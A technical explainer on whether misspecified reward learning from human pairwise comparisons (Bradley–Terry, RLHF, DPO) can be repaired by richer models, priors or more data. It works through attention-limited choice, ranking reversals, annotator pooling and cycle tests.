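# Can a richer model, a prior or more data repair misspecified reward learning from human comparisons?

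## What does learning a reward from comparisons assume about people?

Reward learning from human comparisons is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what the system should aim for. People compare two options, such as two chatbot answers or two short clips of a simulated robot, and pick the better one. From many such picks, a program estimates each option's reward, a number that is higher for better options. Further training then pushes the system towards options with high reward. Developers use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

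Learning a reward from comparisons requires a rule that gives the probability that a person chooses A over B, given the reward of each. People do not follow the usual rule exactly, and systematic departures from it bias the learned reward. The rule's assumptions determine whether a more flexible model, more comparisons or a Bayesian prior (a statement, made before seeing the data, of which rewards are plausible) can remove this bias.

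### From choices to numbers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) extended the method to deep neural networks. Their contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to answer. In a separate experiment, about an hour of human feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 two-way comparisons.

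Each record in such a dataset holds a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the record doesn't show whether the reason was its accuracy, length or cautious tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, because a labeller may mistake a longer response for a more helpful one or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

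The standard rule for linking reward to choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options, and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues point out that the rule resembles the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Equivalently, under Bradley–Terry, r_A − r_B equals the log odds of choosing A over B, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

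We can therefore convert a choice share into a reward gap. If 73% of choices go to A, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's reward exceeds B's by about 1. A share of 88% corresponds to a gap of about 2, 27% to about −1, and 50% to 0.

The reward model, the function that developers fit to the comparisons, is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts it to maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum, over all comparisons, of

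log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A comparison contributes almost nothing to the sum when the model already gives the chosen response a much higher reward, and a large negative amount when the model gives the rejected response a much higher reward. If people compare a single pair 100 times and choose A 73 times, the sum is 73 log σ(d) + 27 log σ(−d), where d is the fitted gap in reward. It peaks where σ(d) = 0.73, at a gap of about 1. With one pair, then, the choice share alone determines the fitted gap. Real datasets contain very many pairs with few labels each, so the network has to apply what it learns about one response to similar ones. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, the fit reduces to logistic regression on the differences in those features.

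RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this stage. The penalty has a weight, τ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, does without a separate reward model, and its derivation shows how much of the original assumption survives. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: for any reward r, the best language model under the penalised objective gives response y to prompt x the probability

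π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + τ log Z(x).

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels from the difference r_A − r_B. This leaves the Bradley–Terry likelihood written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which training can maximise directly. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the rewritten form can express every class of rewards that Bradley–Terry can. DPO therefore changes the computation but keeps Bradley–Terry's assumptions about how people choose, so if those assumptions are wrong for the people who supplied the labels, DPO is misspecified too.

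### What comparisons can fix

Even if people followed the rule perfectly, no number of comparisons could reveal whether a constant c had been added to every reward. The constant cancels in the difference, since (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B, so every choice probability stays the same.

Statisticians discuss such cases in terms of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, apart from differences that don't matter. Explanations are observationally equivalent if they give the data exactly the same probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes telling the true model apart from observationally equivalent alternatives as the defining challenge of econometrics.

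The free constant in Bradley–Terry is harmless. It can differ between prompts, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. Rawat gives a small example with two engine states and two actions, keep or replace. Running the DPO formula backwards recovers rewards that are 0.76 too low in one state and 0.10 too high in the other, yet every predicted preference is exactly right. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards differing only by such a shift also lead to the same optimal language model. Practitioners pick a convenient value. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, set the constant so that their contractors' demonstration answers scored zero on average.

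To determine the reward up to a constant, the comparisons must link the options together. For a finite set of items, *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the classical condition, a strongly connected comparison graph, meaning that a chain of recorded wins leads from any item to any other. Without it, the data may contain an item that never loses, whose fitted reward then grows without bound, or two groups of items that nobody has compared with each other.

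An ambiguity is far more serious when two explanations fit the comparisons equally well but rank the options differently. Bradley–Terry rules this out by assumption, which is one reason to examine that assumption closely.

### Three different faults

A learned reward can be wrong because there is too little data, because the reward model is too simple, or because the human model, the assumed rule for how people's choices depend on their reward, is false. These faults can look alike in the learned reward, but they need different repairs.

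Scarcity of data is the most familiar. If 73 of 100 choices favour A, ordinary sampling error leaves the gap anywhere between roughly 0.6 and 1.5. With 7,300 out of 10,000 the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04. Human judgements are noisy enough for this to matter: the contractors who labelled Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. (That is a rate of agreement and should not be read as a choice share. Two people who each independently choose A 84% of the time will agree in about 73% of cases.)

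A reward model can also fail because it is too simple. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to about a page, and shorter ones beyond that. A model whose reward can only rise or only fall steadily with length will miss this turning point, however many comparisons it is trained on.

A false human model is harder to spot, because it distorts how the data are interpreted even when they are plentiful and clean. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a mild case early on. Under Bradley–Terry, a person almost never picks the worse option once the reward gap is large, but real people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the answer is. So they assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. With this change, the reward gap implied by a 90% choice share rises from 2.2 to 2.8. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) goes further and fits the rate of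 random answers to the data, for several competing accounts of what people judge when they compare two clips.

Random slips are among the milder departures from these assumptions. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that a single reward determines human preference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two ways this assumption fails. First, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities dominate different comparisons, and no assignment of one number to each option can reproduce those preferences. Second, different annotators want different things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading Bradley–Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process", which seems about right, though it leaves open how widely the approximation holds.

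A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. This can happen because the reward model is too simple or because the human model is false, so the advice to use "a richer model class" is ambiguous. It can mean a richer reward model, such as a larger network that can express more intricate rewards, or a richer human model, with extra parameters for error rates, biases or habits. A larger network does not correct for the slips in the example above. As long as the training objective is plain Bradley–Terry, even the best possible network will convert a 90% share into a reward gap of 2.2.

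### Choices filtered through attention

One particular departure from Bradley–Terry brings out the difficulty well, and it is a plausible one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, takes as the target of learning the deliberative reward, written R\*: the value a person would assign to an option after taking in everything relevant. Let Δ be the difference in deliberative reward between A and B. Xing then supposes that actual choices follow

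log odds of choosing A over B = η + βΔ.

The attention multiplier β, which is never negative, sets how much of the real difference shows up in the choice. The default η is a push towards one option caused by something other than its deliberative reward, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. If η = 0 and β = 1 everywhere, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry with R\* as the reward. If β is any other positive constant, the scale of the reward changes but the ranking does not. Problems arise when β varies between comparisons.

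The form of the equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory of how people decide when examining evidence takes effort. In Xing's version, a person picks the way of deciding that maximises expected payoff minus an effort penalty of κ for each unit of information that the choice carries about the evidence. If this leaves some chance of either choice, the log odds equal the payoff difference divided by κ, plus α. So β corresponds to 1/κ, and the harder an answer is to check, the less its real quality affects the choice. The term α reflects how often the person would choose each option on average across all the evidence they might have seen, so it acts as a habit that doesn't vary with the quality of the particular answers.

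Xing states that the equation is a reduced form, a compact description of behaviour that the theory motivates but does not imply in general. The equation holds exactly only when the evidence is fixed, the person does not know it in advance, and either choice remains possible. Otherwise it is a modelling assumption. The theoretical result applies to a given state of the evidence, while a choice share may average over many states. The result also does not hold if the person already knows for certain which option is better, because they would then always choose it.

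Some evidence suggests that β varies from person to person. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. The slope relating that difference to the log odds of a choice ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Judging angles is very different from judging essays or medical advice, and the slope reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention. Still, a sixfold spread on such a simple task makes it hard to assume that β is constant on a complicated one.

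Now consider a comparison in which 52% of people choose A. The log odds are 0.08, and Bradley–Terry concludes that the two options are nearly equal in reward. With η = 0 that conclusion is right if β = 1 and Δ = 0.08. The same 52% also appears if β = 0.02 and Δ = 4, in which case A is far better and hardly anyone noticed. Xing calls the two situations "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Two competent summaries of a news story might be an instance of closeness. For a hidden difference, think of two fluent answers about a drug, one of which contains a wrong dose that takes ten minutes with a reference book to find. (A default can also produce an even split, by pushing against a real difference and cancelling it.)

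It is tempting to think that an even split at least marks an informative question, because in ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting a label carries the most information about the gap when the outcome is most in doubt. Xing shows that this fails under low attention. With β = 0 and no default, each label is a fair coin toss, as unpredictable as a label can be, and carries no information about Δ whatever. For small β the information in one label is approximately

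½ · σ(η) · (1 − σ(η)) · β² · Var(Δ),

where Var(Δ) is the variance of the difference, a measure of how uncertain it was beforehand. Halving attention thus cuts the information to a quarter. In the example with β = 0.02, if the learner knows only that the difference is either 4 or −4 with equal chance, each label supplies about a thousandth of a bit.

Annotation work hints that hidden differences are real. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and about 80% on the easiest, but about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion may have brought out differences that a single reader missed. It may also have produced some conformity, and the figures don't distinguish between these effects. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already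 acknowledged that success at fitting what labellers reward does not show that their evaluations "capture what we really care about".

### The hope of repair

There is a good case for optimism. Large neural networks can approximate practically any function, so developers can fix an over-simple reward model by using a larger network. Large samples reduce the effect of random noise to almost nothing. When several rewards fit the data equally well, a prior can favour the sensible ones, such as those that rank accurate medical advice above inaccurate advice. And if Bradley–Terry is the problem, developers can let the model learn β and η along with the reward, so they don't need to know in advance how people err.

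Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some reward reproduces the true choice probabilities through the Bradley–Terry formula, the best fit recovers those probabilities for practically every comparison of the kind in the data. When this holds, the standard method does what its users want, at least for predicting choices, given a flexible enough network and enough labels.

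The guarantee holds only if Bradley–Terry can represent the choices. Pukdee and colleagues also show that when it cannot, the fit is the closest approximation the model can express. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only choice probabilities, whereas the target is R\*. A network that perfectly predicts what hurried people pick has learned η + βΔ, and Xing argues that no prior, larger network or further supply of the same labels can by itself separate the two terms.

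## What does a misspecified fit converge to as comparisons accumulate?

As comparisons accumulate, a Bradley–Terry fit converges even when it is misspecified. Its limit, called the pseudo-true reward, matches the true reward R\* up to a harmless constant when the human model is right, but generally differs from it when the model is wrong. More comparisons of the same kind then shrink the sampling error around the pseudo-true reward but leave its gap from R\* unchanged.

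Narrow error bars, or two halves of the data that yield the same ranking, show that the fit is close to its limit, but they would look the same if that limit were wrong. They are therefore weaker evidence of a good dataset than they seem.

### The closest match to people's choices

The limit depends on what Bradley–Terry training minimises. For one pair of options, let p be the actual probability that people choose the first, and let q be the probability that the fitted reward implies. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

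D(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

measures how poorly q stands in for p. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If people split evenly and the fit implies 60%, the divergence is about 0.02. If the fit implies 70%, it is about 0.09, so doubling the miss roughly quadruples the cost.

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected training loss equals a constant, which no choice of reward can change, plus a positive multiple of

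Σ ρ · D(p‖q).

The sum runs over all pairs, and ρ is each pair's share of the comparisons. The pseudo-true reward is therefore the one whose implied choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, had already written the objective in this form, averaging over whatever process proposes the pairs.

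The weights ρ have no effect on the limit when people follow Bradley–Terry, because some reward then brings every divergence to zero at once and is the best fit under any weighting. Dumoulin and colleagues therefore need to assume only that every pair has some chance of appearing. Under misspecification, no reward matches all the pairs, so the fit trades errors on some pairs against errors on others, and ρ determines how much each pair's error counts.

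Pukdee and colleagues checked the convergence in a simulation with 16 items and a small neural network. They altered the true choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, while keeping the pseudo-true reward the same. Between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward's typical distance from the pseudo-true reward fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the data did follow Bradley–Terry, that error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points. (The 6.6 was still edging down at the largest sample, so the permanent part of the error is probably somewhat smaller.)

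### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

An error of a few percentage points can change which option ranks first. Xing gives an example with three options where this happens even though most people choose correctly in every comparison.

The deliberative rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There is no default, and attention varies between pairs, so that the log odds are

- ε for A over B, from a reward difference of 1 and β = ε;
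- ε for A over C, from a difference of 2 and β = ε/2;
- 5ε for B over C, from a difference of 1 and β = 5ε.

Here ε is a small positive number. B and C could be short answers, so readers comparing them see C's mistake at once, while A could be a long answer whose merits take effort to find. In all three comparisons, the majority favours the better option.

To find the pseudo-true reward, fix C's reward at 0 and write x for A's and y for B's. Near an even split, the KL divergence between two choice probabilities is approximately one eighth of the squared difference in their log odds. With equal numbers of comparisons on each pair, the fit therefore minimises

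(x − y − ε)² + (x − ε)² + (y − 5ε)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives

2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε,

and the solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The fit ranks B above A. B's lopsided wins over C push B up, while A's narrow wins over C hold A down, and A's equally narrow wins over B are too weak to make up the difference.

The least-squares calculation is exact only in the limit of small ε, but Xing reports that the reversal still occurs at ε = 0.4. People then choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. Solving the full Bradley–Terry conditions for these shares gives rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit implies that people choose A over B 47% of the time, not 60%.

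Here more data make the ranking worse. With 100 labels on each pair, sampling error is larger than the fitted gap between A and B, so A comes out first by luck in roughly a quarter of datasets. With 10,000 labels on each pair, A almost never comes out first.

### The mix of comparisons changes the answer

In this example, the log odds from A to C by way of B sum to ε + 5ε = 6ε, but the direct comparison gives only ε. No scalar reward can match both (the next section covers such cycle sums), so the fit has to spread the discrepancy of 5ε over the three pairs. Under least squares, each pair's share is inversely proportional to its weight ρ, so the fit is closest on the pairs that people compare most often.

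The fitted gap between A and B is therefore ε minus that pair's share of 5ε, so A scores higher than B only if the share is below one fifth. The table gives the solutions to the same equations for different mixes of comparisons.

| Share of comparisons on A–B, A–C and B–C | Fitted reward of A | Fitted reward of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 2.25ε | 3.75ε | B |
| one third each | 2.67ε | 3.33ε | B |
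| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3ε | 3ε | tie |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 3.14ε | 2.86ε | A |

Only the allocation of questions differs between the rows; the people, options and choice probabilities are the same. If the log odds had been ε, 6ε and 5ε instead, every allocation would have given 6ε for A, 5ε for B and 0 for C.

A developer could in principle choose the mix of comparisons that gives the right ranking, but only by already knowing that ranking. In practice, the mix usually depends on how developers generate responses. Dumoulin and colleagues describe drawing both responses independently from the language model as a common choice. Most comparisons are then between two typical responses. An unusual response, whether exceptionally good or subtly harmful, appears in few comparisons, and the fitted reward can be badly wrong on those with little effect on the total loss. If the developer later generates responses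 with a newer model, the weights on the comparisons change, and the pseudo-true reward may change too, even if the annotators judge exactly as before.

### Pooling people who disagree

Ordinary disagreement among annotators can cause such a reversal even without uneven attention. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks the options by their Borda count if the comparisons cover all pairs equally and the reward model can assign any number to any option. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people choose it over the others.

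The reason is short. At the best fit, nudging one option's reward up or down can't improve the likelihood, and with equal sampling this requires, for every option a,

Σ σ(r_a − r_c) = Σ P(a over c),

where both sums run over all the other options c. In words, the fit reproduces each option's total wins. An option with a higher fitted reward has higher predicted total wins, so it must have higher actual total wins too. Siththaranjan and colleagues include a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives the same result without the penalty. It accounts for Xing's reversal as well. At ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%.

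Siththaranjan and colleagues construct their own reversal using only disagreement between people. For 60% of people, option a is worth 10, and for the rest it is worth 0. For 90% of people, option b is worth 3, and for the rest it is worth 1. Option c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Each person always picks the option worth more to them, so a wins 60% of its comparisons with b and 60% with c, and b wins 90% of its comparisons with c. All three majorities agree with the order of the averages. Yet the Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c (counting each option as splitting evenly with itself), so the fit ranks b first.

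These shares nearly match the 60%, 60% and 88% in Xing's example, where nobody disagreed and the distortion came entirely from attention. A developer who saw only the shares couldn't tell which explanation was true.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a pooled fit still ranks options by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, and a mild further condition holds. Their counterexample breaks the same-distribution condition because opinions about a are far more spread out than opinions about b, while everyone agrees about c.

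Pooling comparisons discards how strongly people prefer one option to another. An option's Borda count is the average of its position in each person's ranking, so someone who gains 7 from having a instead of b counts no more than someone who gains 0.1. In one simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues number the options from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone, while each option from 0.8 upwards is worth double its number to half the people and nothing to the other half, so every option's average value equals its number. The learned reward closely followed the Borda count, which is only 0.5 for option 0.9, the same as for option 0.4, even though option 0.9 has more than twice the average value.

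Whether this is a fault depends on what the reward is for. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US federal aid for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but does much more harm to poorer students. They also warn that a reward reflecting how strongly people feel would favor whoever has the most extreme preferences. In an experiment with language models, they trained a reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, with no record of which was which. It preferred the harmful response for about 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot.

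Borda scores also depend on which other options are in the pool. In the example with a, b and c, adding a near-copy of b that people find exactly as good as b gives a and b equal scores, and adding a second puts a ahead. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard fit is sensitive to near-copies in general and proposes giving an option less weight when it closely resembles others. This sensitivity matters for language models because they often produce many rewordings of the same answer. Annotators can also change the ranking by misreporting their preferences. If just over a tenth of the annotators, all of them supporters of a, falsely claimed to prefer c to b, b's total would fall below a's.

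A fit can contradict the majorities even when every pair gets the same number of comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of features. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the learned ranking respect the majorities whenever these are consistent with a single ranking. Reweighting would put A first in Xing's example, because all three majorities there are right. It wouldn't help with the Pell Grant, where the majority preference is itself the problem, or in cases where a default pushes most people towards the worse option.

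A cleverer procedure can't always recover the average value from the same labels either. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with two options, the first worth 0 to everyone. If the second is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, its average value is 1, so it is better than the first. If it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, its average is −1, so it is worse. In both populations, half the people choose each option, so any method that uses only the choices must give the same answer for both and will be wrong about one of them.

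### How many labels weak attention costs

Reaching the limit can take a great many labels when attention is weak. Xing calculates how many in a deliberately easy setting with one pair and no default, where the learner knows β and only has to determine whether the reward gap is δ or −δ.

The answer depends on how different the labels look in the two cases. The KL divergence between the two distributions of a single label is βδ · tanh(βδ/2), which is never more than (βδ)²/2. Divergences add up over independent labels, and any test that errs with probability at most α, whichever case holds, needs a total of at least 2(1 − 2α)². The number of labels n must therefore satisfy

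n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

With δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 3 labels at β = 1 and 324 at β = 0.1, so cutting attention to a tenth multiplies the minimum by a hundred. No method can use fewer labels than this, and ordinary methods need more. A simple majority vote needs 11 labels at β = 1 and nearly 1,100 at β = 0.1 to reach the same error rate.

The bound depends on β and δ only through their product. The drug answer with the hidden wrong dose, where β = 0.02 and the gap was 4, therefore needs at least 506 labels, as does a pair of nearly equal answers with β = 1 and a gap of 0.08. Getting the sign wrong could hurt someone in the first case but matters very little in the second.

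With enough labels, the learner gets the sign right here, but only because there is no default. Suppose the drug comparison also had a default of −0.2, perhaps because the dangerous answer came in a more familiar format. The log odds would be −0.2 + 0.08 = −0.12, and 47% of people would choose the better answer. After 100 labels, the comparison would look like a toss-up. After 10,000, a learner that ignored the default would assign a probability close to 1 to the dangerous answer being better.

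Weak attention greatly increases the number of comparisons needed because a label can be as unpredictable as a coin toss and still carry little information about the reward. If gaps of 1 and −1 are equally likely beforehand and there is no default, the label has one bit of entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, whatever β is. At β = 1, 0.84 bits of entropy remain once the gap is known, so the label carries 0.16 bits about the gap. At β = 0.1, it carries less than 0.002 bits.

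This complicates active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next comparison for people to judge, often the one whose outcome it is least certain about. Such a rule can repeatedly select pairs whose differences annotators can't see. It also changes the weights ρ, and therefore the pseudo-true reward. That change isn't guaranteed to help, though it does in Xing's three-option example, where the fit's prediction is least certain for the A–B comparison and extra labels there eventually put A ahead.

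Xing extends the bound from one pair to a set of candidate rewards, and the bound still holds when the algorithm chooses each question based on all earlier answers. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely candidates and every comparison has a gap of 1 or −1 under each. Identifying the right candidate with at least 90% probability then takes at least 11 labels at β = 1 and about 1,100 at β = 0.1. Getting people to look more carefully helps more than choosing better questions. In the single-pair problem, raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the minimum from 324 labels to 81.

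## Can a more flexible reward model remove the bias?

A more flexible reward model removes the bias if people's choices follow Bradley–Terry and the old model was too simple to express their reward. If people choose in some other way, a more flexible model is not enough. Often no reward function that assigns one number to each option can reproduce their choices, however large the network. In other cases the network reproduces the choices perfectly but still learns the wrong reward.

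### Where flexibility works

Suppose people value a one-page answer at 1 and half-page and two-page answers at 0, and choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model multiplies length by a single weight and every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting weight is slightly negative, so the model ranks the half-page answer first. A network that can give each length its own value recovers the true rewards.

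Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a much more general result of this kind. Reward datasets usually compare each response only once, so N responses give about N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate N unrelated scores. A network overcomes this shortage by generalising between responses with similar embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to summarise a prompt and response. Sun and colleagues show that the predicted choice probabilities converge to the real ones if choices follow Bradley–Terry, the reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding, and training comes close to the best fit. The predicted differences in reward also converge to the real ones over most of the range of embeddings.

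The reward gaps converge less evenly than the probabilities. An error in a predicted probability p is multiplied by 1/(p(1 − p)) in the reward gap, which is 4 at an even split and about 100 at 99%. Comparisons therefore give the most accurate gaps when the two responses have similar rewards. The guaranteed rate of convergence also falls steeply as the embedding grows. The error bound shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons, with exponent s/(s + d), where d is the number of dimensions and s measures how smooth the reward is. For s = 4, the exponent is 0.5 with 4 dimensions and 0.004 with 1,000. The theorem thus establishes that the limit is right, but not that a real network gets close to it with a realistic number of labels.

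### The cycle test

Under Bradley–Terry, giving each option a single number constrains the choice probabilities as well as the ranking. Suppose people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1. The model multiplies these odds, so it predicts that people choose A over C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If they choose A only 75% of the time, which is 3 to 1, no scalar reward fits all three pairs, even though the majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

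The mismatch shows up in the cycle sum, the total of the log odds around a closed loop of comparisons. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives log 2 + log 3 − log 3 = log 2, or about 0.69. Xing proves that when the comparisons link all the options and no choice is certain, a scalar reward reproduces the log odds exactly if and only if every cycle sum is zero.

If the log odds for each pair are r_i − r_j, then the sum around any loop adds each reward once and subtracts it once, so the total is zero. Conversely, suppose all cycle sums are zero. Pick a reference option and give it a reward of 0. Define every other option's reward as the sum of the log odds along a chain of comparisons from that option to the reference. If two chains gave different sums, going out along one and back along the other would give a non-zero total, and that round trip would contain a loop with a non-zero cycle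 sum. Every chain therefore gives the same reward. For any compared pair i and j, the chain that goes from i directly to j and then on to the reference gives r_i = ℓ_ij + r_j, where ℓ_ij is the log odds of choosing i over j, so ℓ_ij = r_i − r_j as required.

The argument applies to any reward model that outputs one number per option, whether it is a lookup table or the largest neural network.

Uneven attention generally makes the cycle sums non-zero. Without defaults, the sum for three options is

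β_AB · Δ_AB + β_BC · Δ_BC − β_AC · (Δ_AB + Δ_BC),

where each Δ is a gap in deliberative reward. For this to be zero, the attention multiplier for A and C has to equal the average of the other two multipliers, weighted by the gaps. There is no reason why people's attention should obey such a rule. In Xing's three-option reversal, the average is 3ε and the actual multiplier is ε/2, which leaves a cycle sum of 5ε.

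A group of annotators can fail the test even if each follows Bradley–Terry and all share the same deliberative reward. Suppose half have β = 0.45 and half β = 2.70, the extremes among the participants who judged tilted bars, and the three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. Together they pick the better option 77% of the time when the gap is 1 and 85% when it is 2. The cycle sum of the log odds is then 1.23 + 1.23 − 1.76 = 0.70. If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit still ranks the options correctly, because the share of correct choices rises with the gap. A non-zero cycle sum therefore doesn't prove that the learned ranking is wrong.

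Nor does a zero cycle sum prove that it is right. Suppose attention is the same everywhere, and each option also attracts people through some feature of its own, such as its length or format, by an amount b. The default for a pair is then b_i − b_j, which cancels around every loop just as a reward does. Xing points out that the scalar

r_i = βR\*_i + b_i

fits the data exactly. Say a plain but correct answer has a deliberative reward of 1 and a neatly formatted wrong one has 0, with β = 0.5, and the formatting is worth 1 in log odds. The learned rewards are 0.5 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. Only 38% of people choose the correct answer, and the model predicts this share perfectly.

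A default of this kind is harder to catch than a cycle, because every measure of fit looks excellent.

### What a scalar leaves out

When the cycle sums aren't zero, the log odds split into a part that a scalar reward can express and a cyclic part that it can't. This split comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which also shows that the scores in the scalar part generalise the Borda count to incomplete and unbalanced comparisons. In Xing's reversal, with equally many comparisons of each pair, the split is as follows.

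| Comparison | Observed log odds | Scalar part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | −0.67ε | 1.67ε |
| B over C | 5ε | 3.33ε | 1.67ε |
| C over A | −ε | −2.67ε | 1.67ε |
| Cycle sum | 5ε | 0 | 5ε |

People correctly prefer A to B, but the scalar part has the opposite sign. Discarding the cyclic part discards A's win.

Xing also calculates how much predictive accuracy the best scalar fit loses. The fit's log odds are off by the cyclic part, so the same near-even approximation that gave the reversal puts the loss per comparison at about one eighth of the cyclic part's mean square, weighted by how often each pair appears. At ε = 0.4 this gives 0.08 bits, while solving the fit exactly gives 0.06, so the approximation is rough but usable at that scale.

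To look for cycles in real data, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and treated the models as the options. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds.

Sampling noise produces some cyclic part even when Bradley–Terry is true, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry and simulated new votes from the fit 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations, and its 95th percentile was 3.5%. Few simulations had a share as high as the observed one (p = 0.008), which is good evidence against any scalar score for these votes.

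The best scalar lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, close to the 0.0038 that the one-eighth rule predicts. Part of that loss is noise, and Xing's rough correction reduces it to 0.0013 bits. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. p then rises to 0.06 on the same pairs, and the excess is no longer significant if sparsely compared pairs are also included. No single loop of three models stands out.

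Uneven attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling. The votes combine many people and prompts, and disagreement alone can create cycles. In the example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, differences in taste alone produced choice shares of 60%, 60% and 90%, which give a cycle sum of 2.2.

Cycles can matter even when the loss is tiny. The three-option reversal produces a loss of about 0.0034 bits at ε = 0.08, when the majorities are 52%, 52% and 60%, and the fit still puts B above A. The loss measures how well a reward predicts choices, so getting a narrow majority wrong adds little to it, even if the deliberative gap behind that majority is large. Ordinary reward datasets rarely compare the same responses often enough to estimate a cycle sum, so they don't allow the same test.

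### Can a richer representation make things worse?

Dong, Yu and Poupart, in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that flexibility can do active harm. A reward model can only give different rewards to responses with different embeddings. For any reward built on an embedding, they split the excess loss, meaning the average KL divergence from people's real choice probabilities, exactly into

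- an embedding loss, the divergence between the real probabilities and their averages over pairs that the embedding can't tell apart, and
- an agreement cost, the divergence between those averages and the reward's predictions.

A finer embedding reduces the embedding loss. It can also raise the agreement cost, by exposing cycles that the averaging had hidden.

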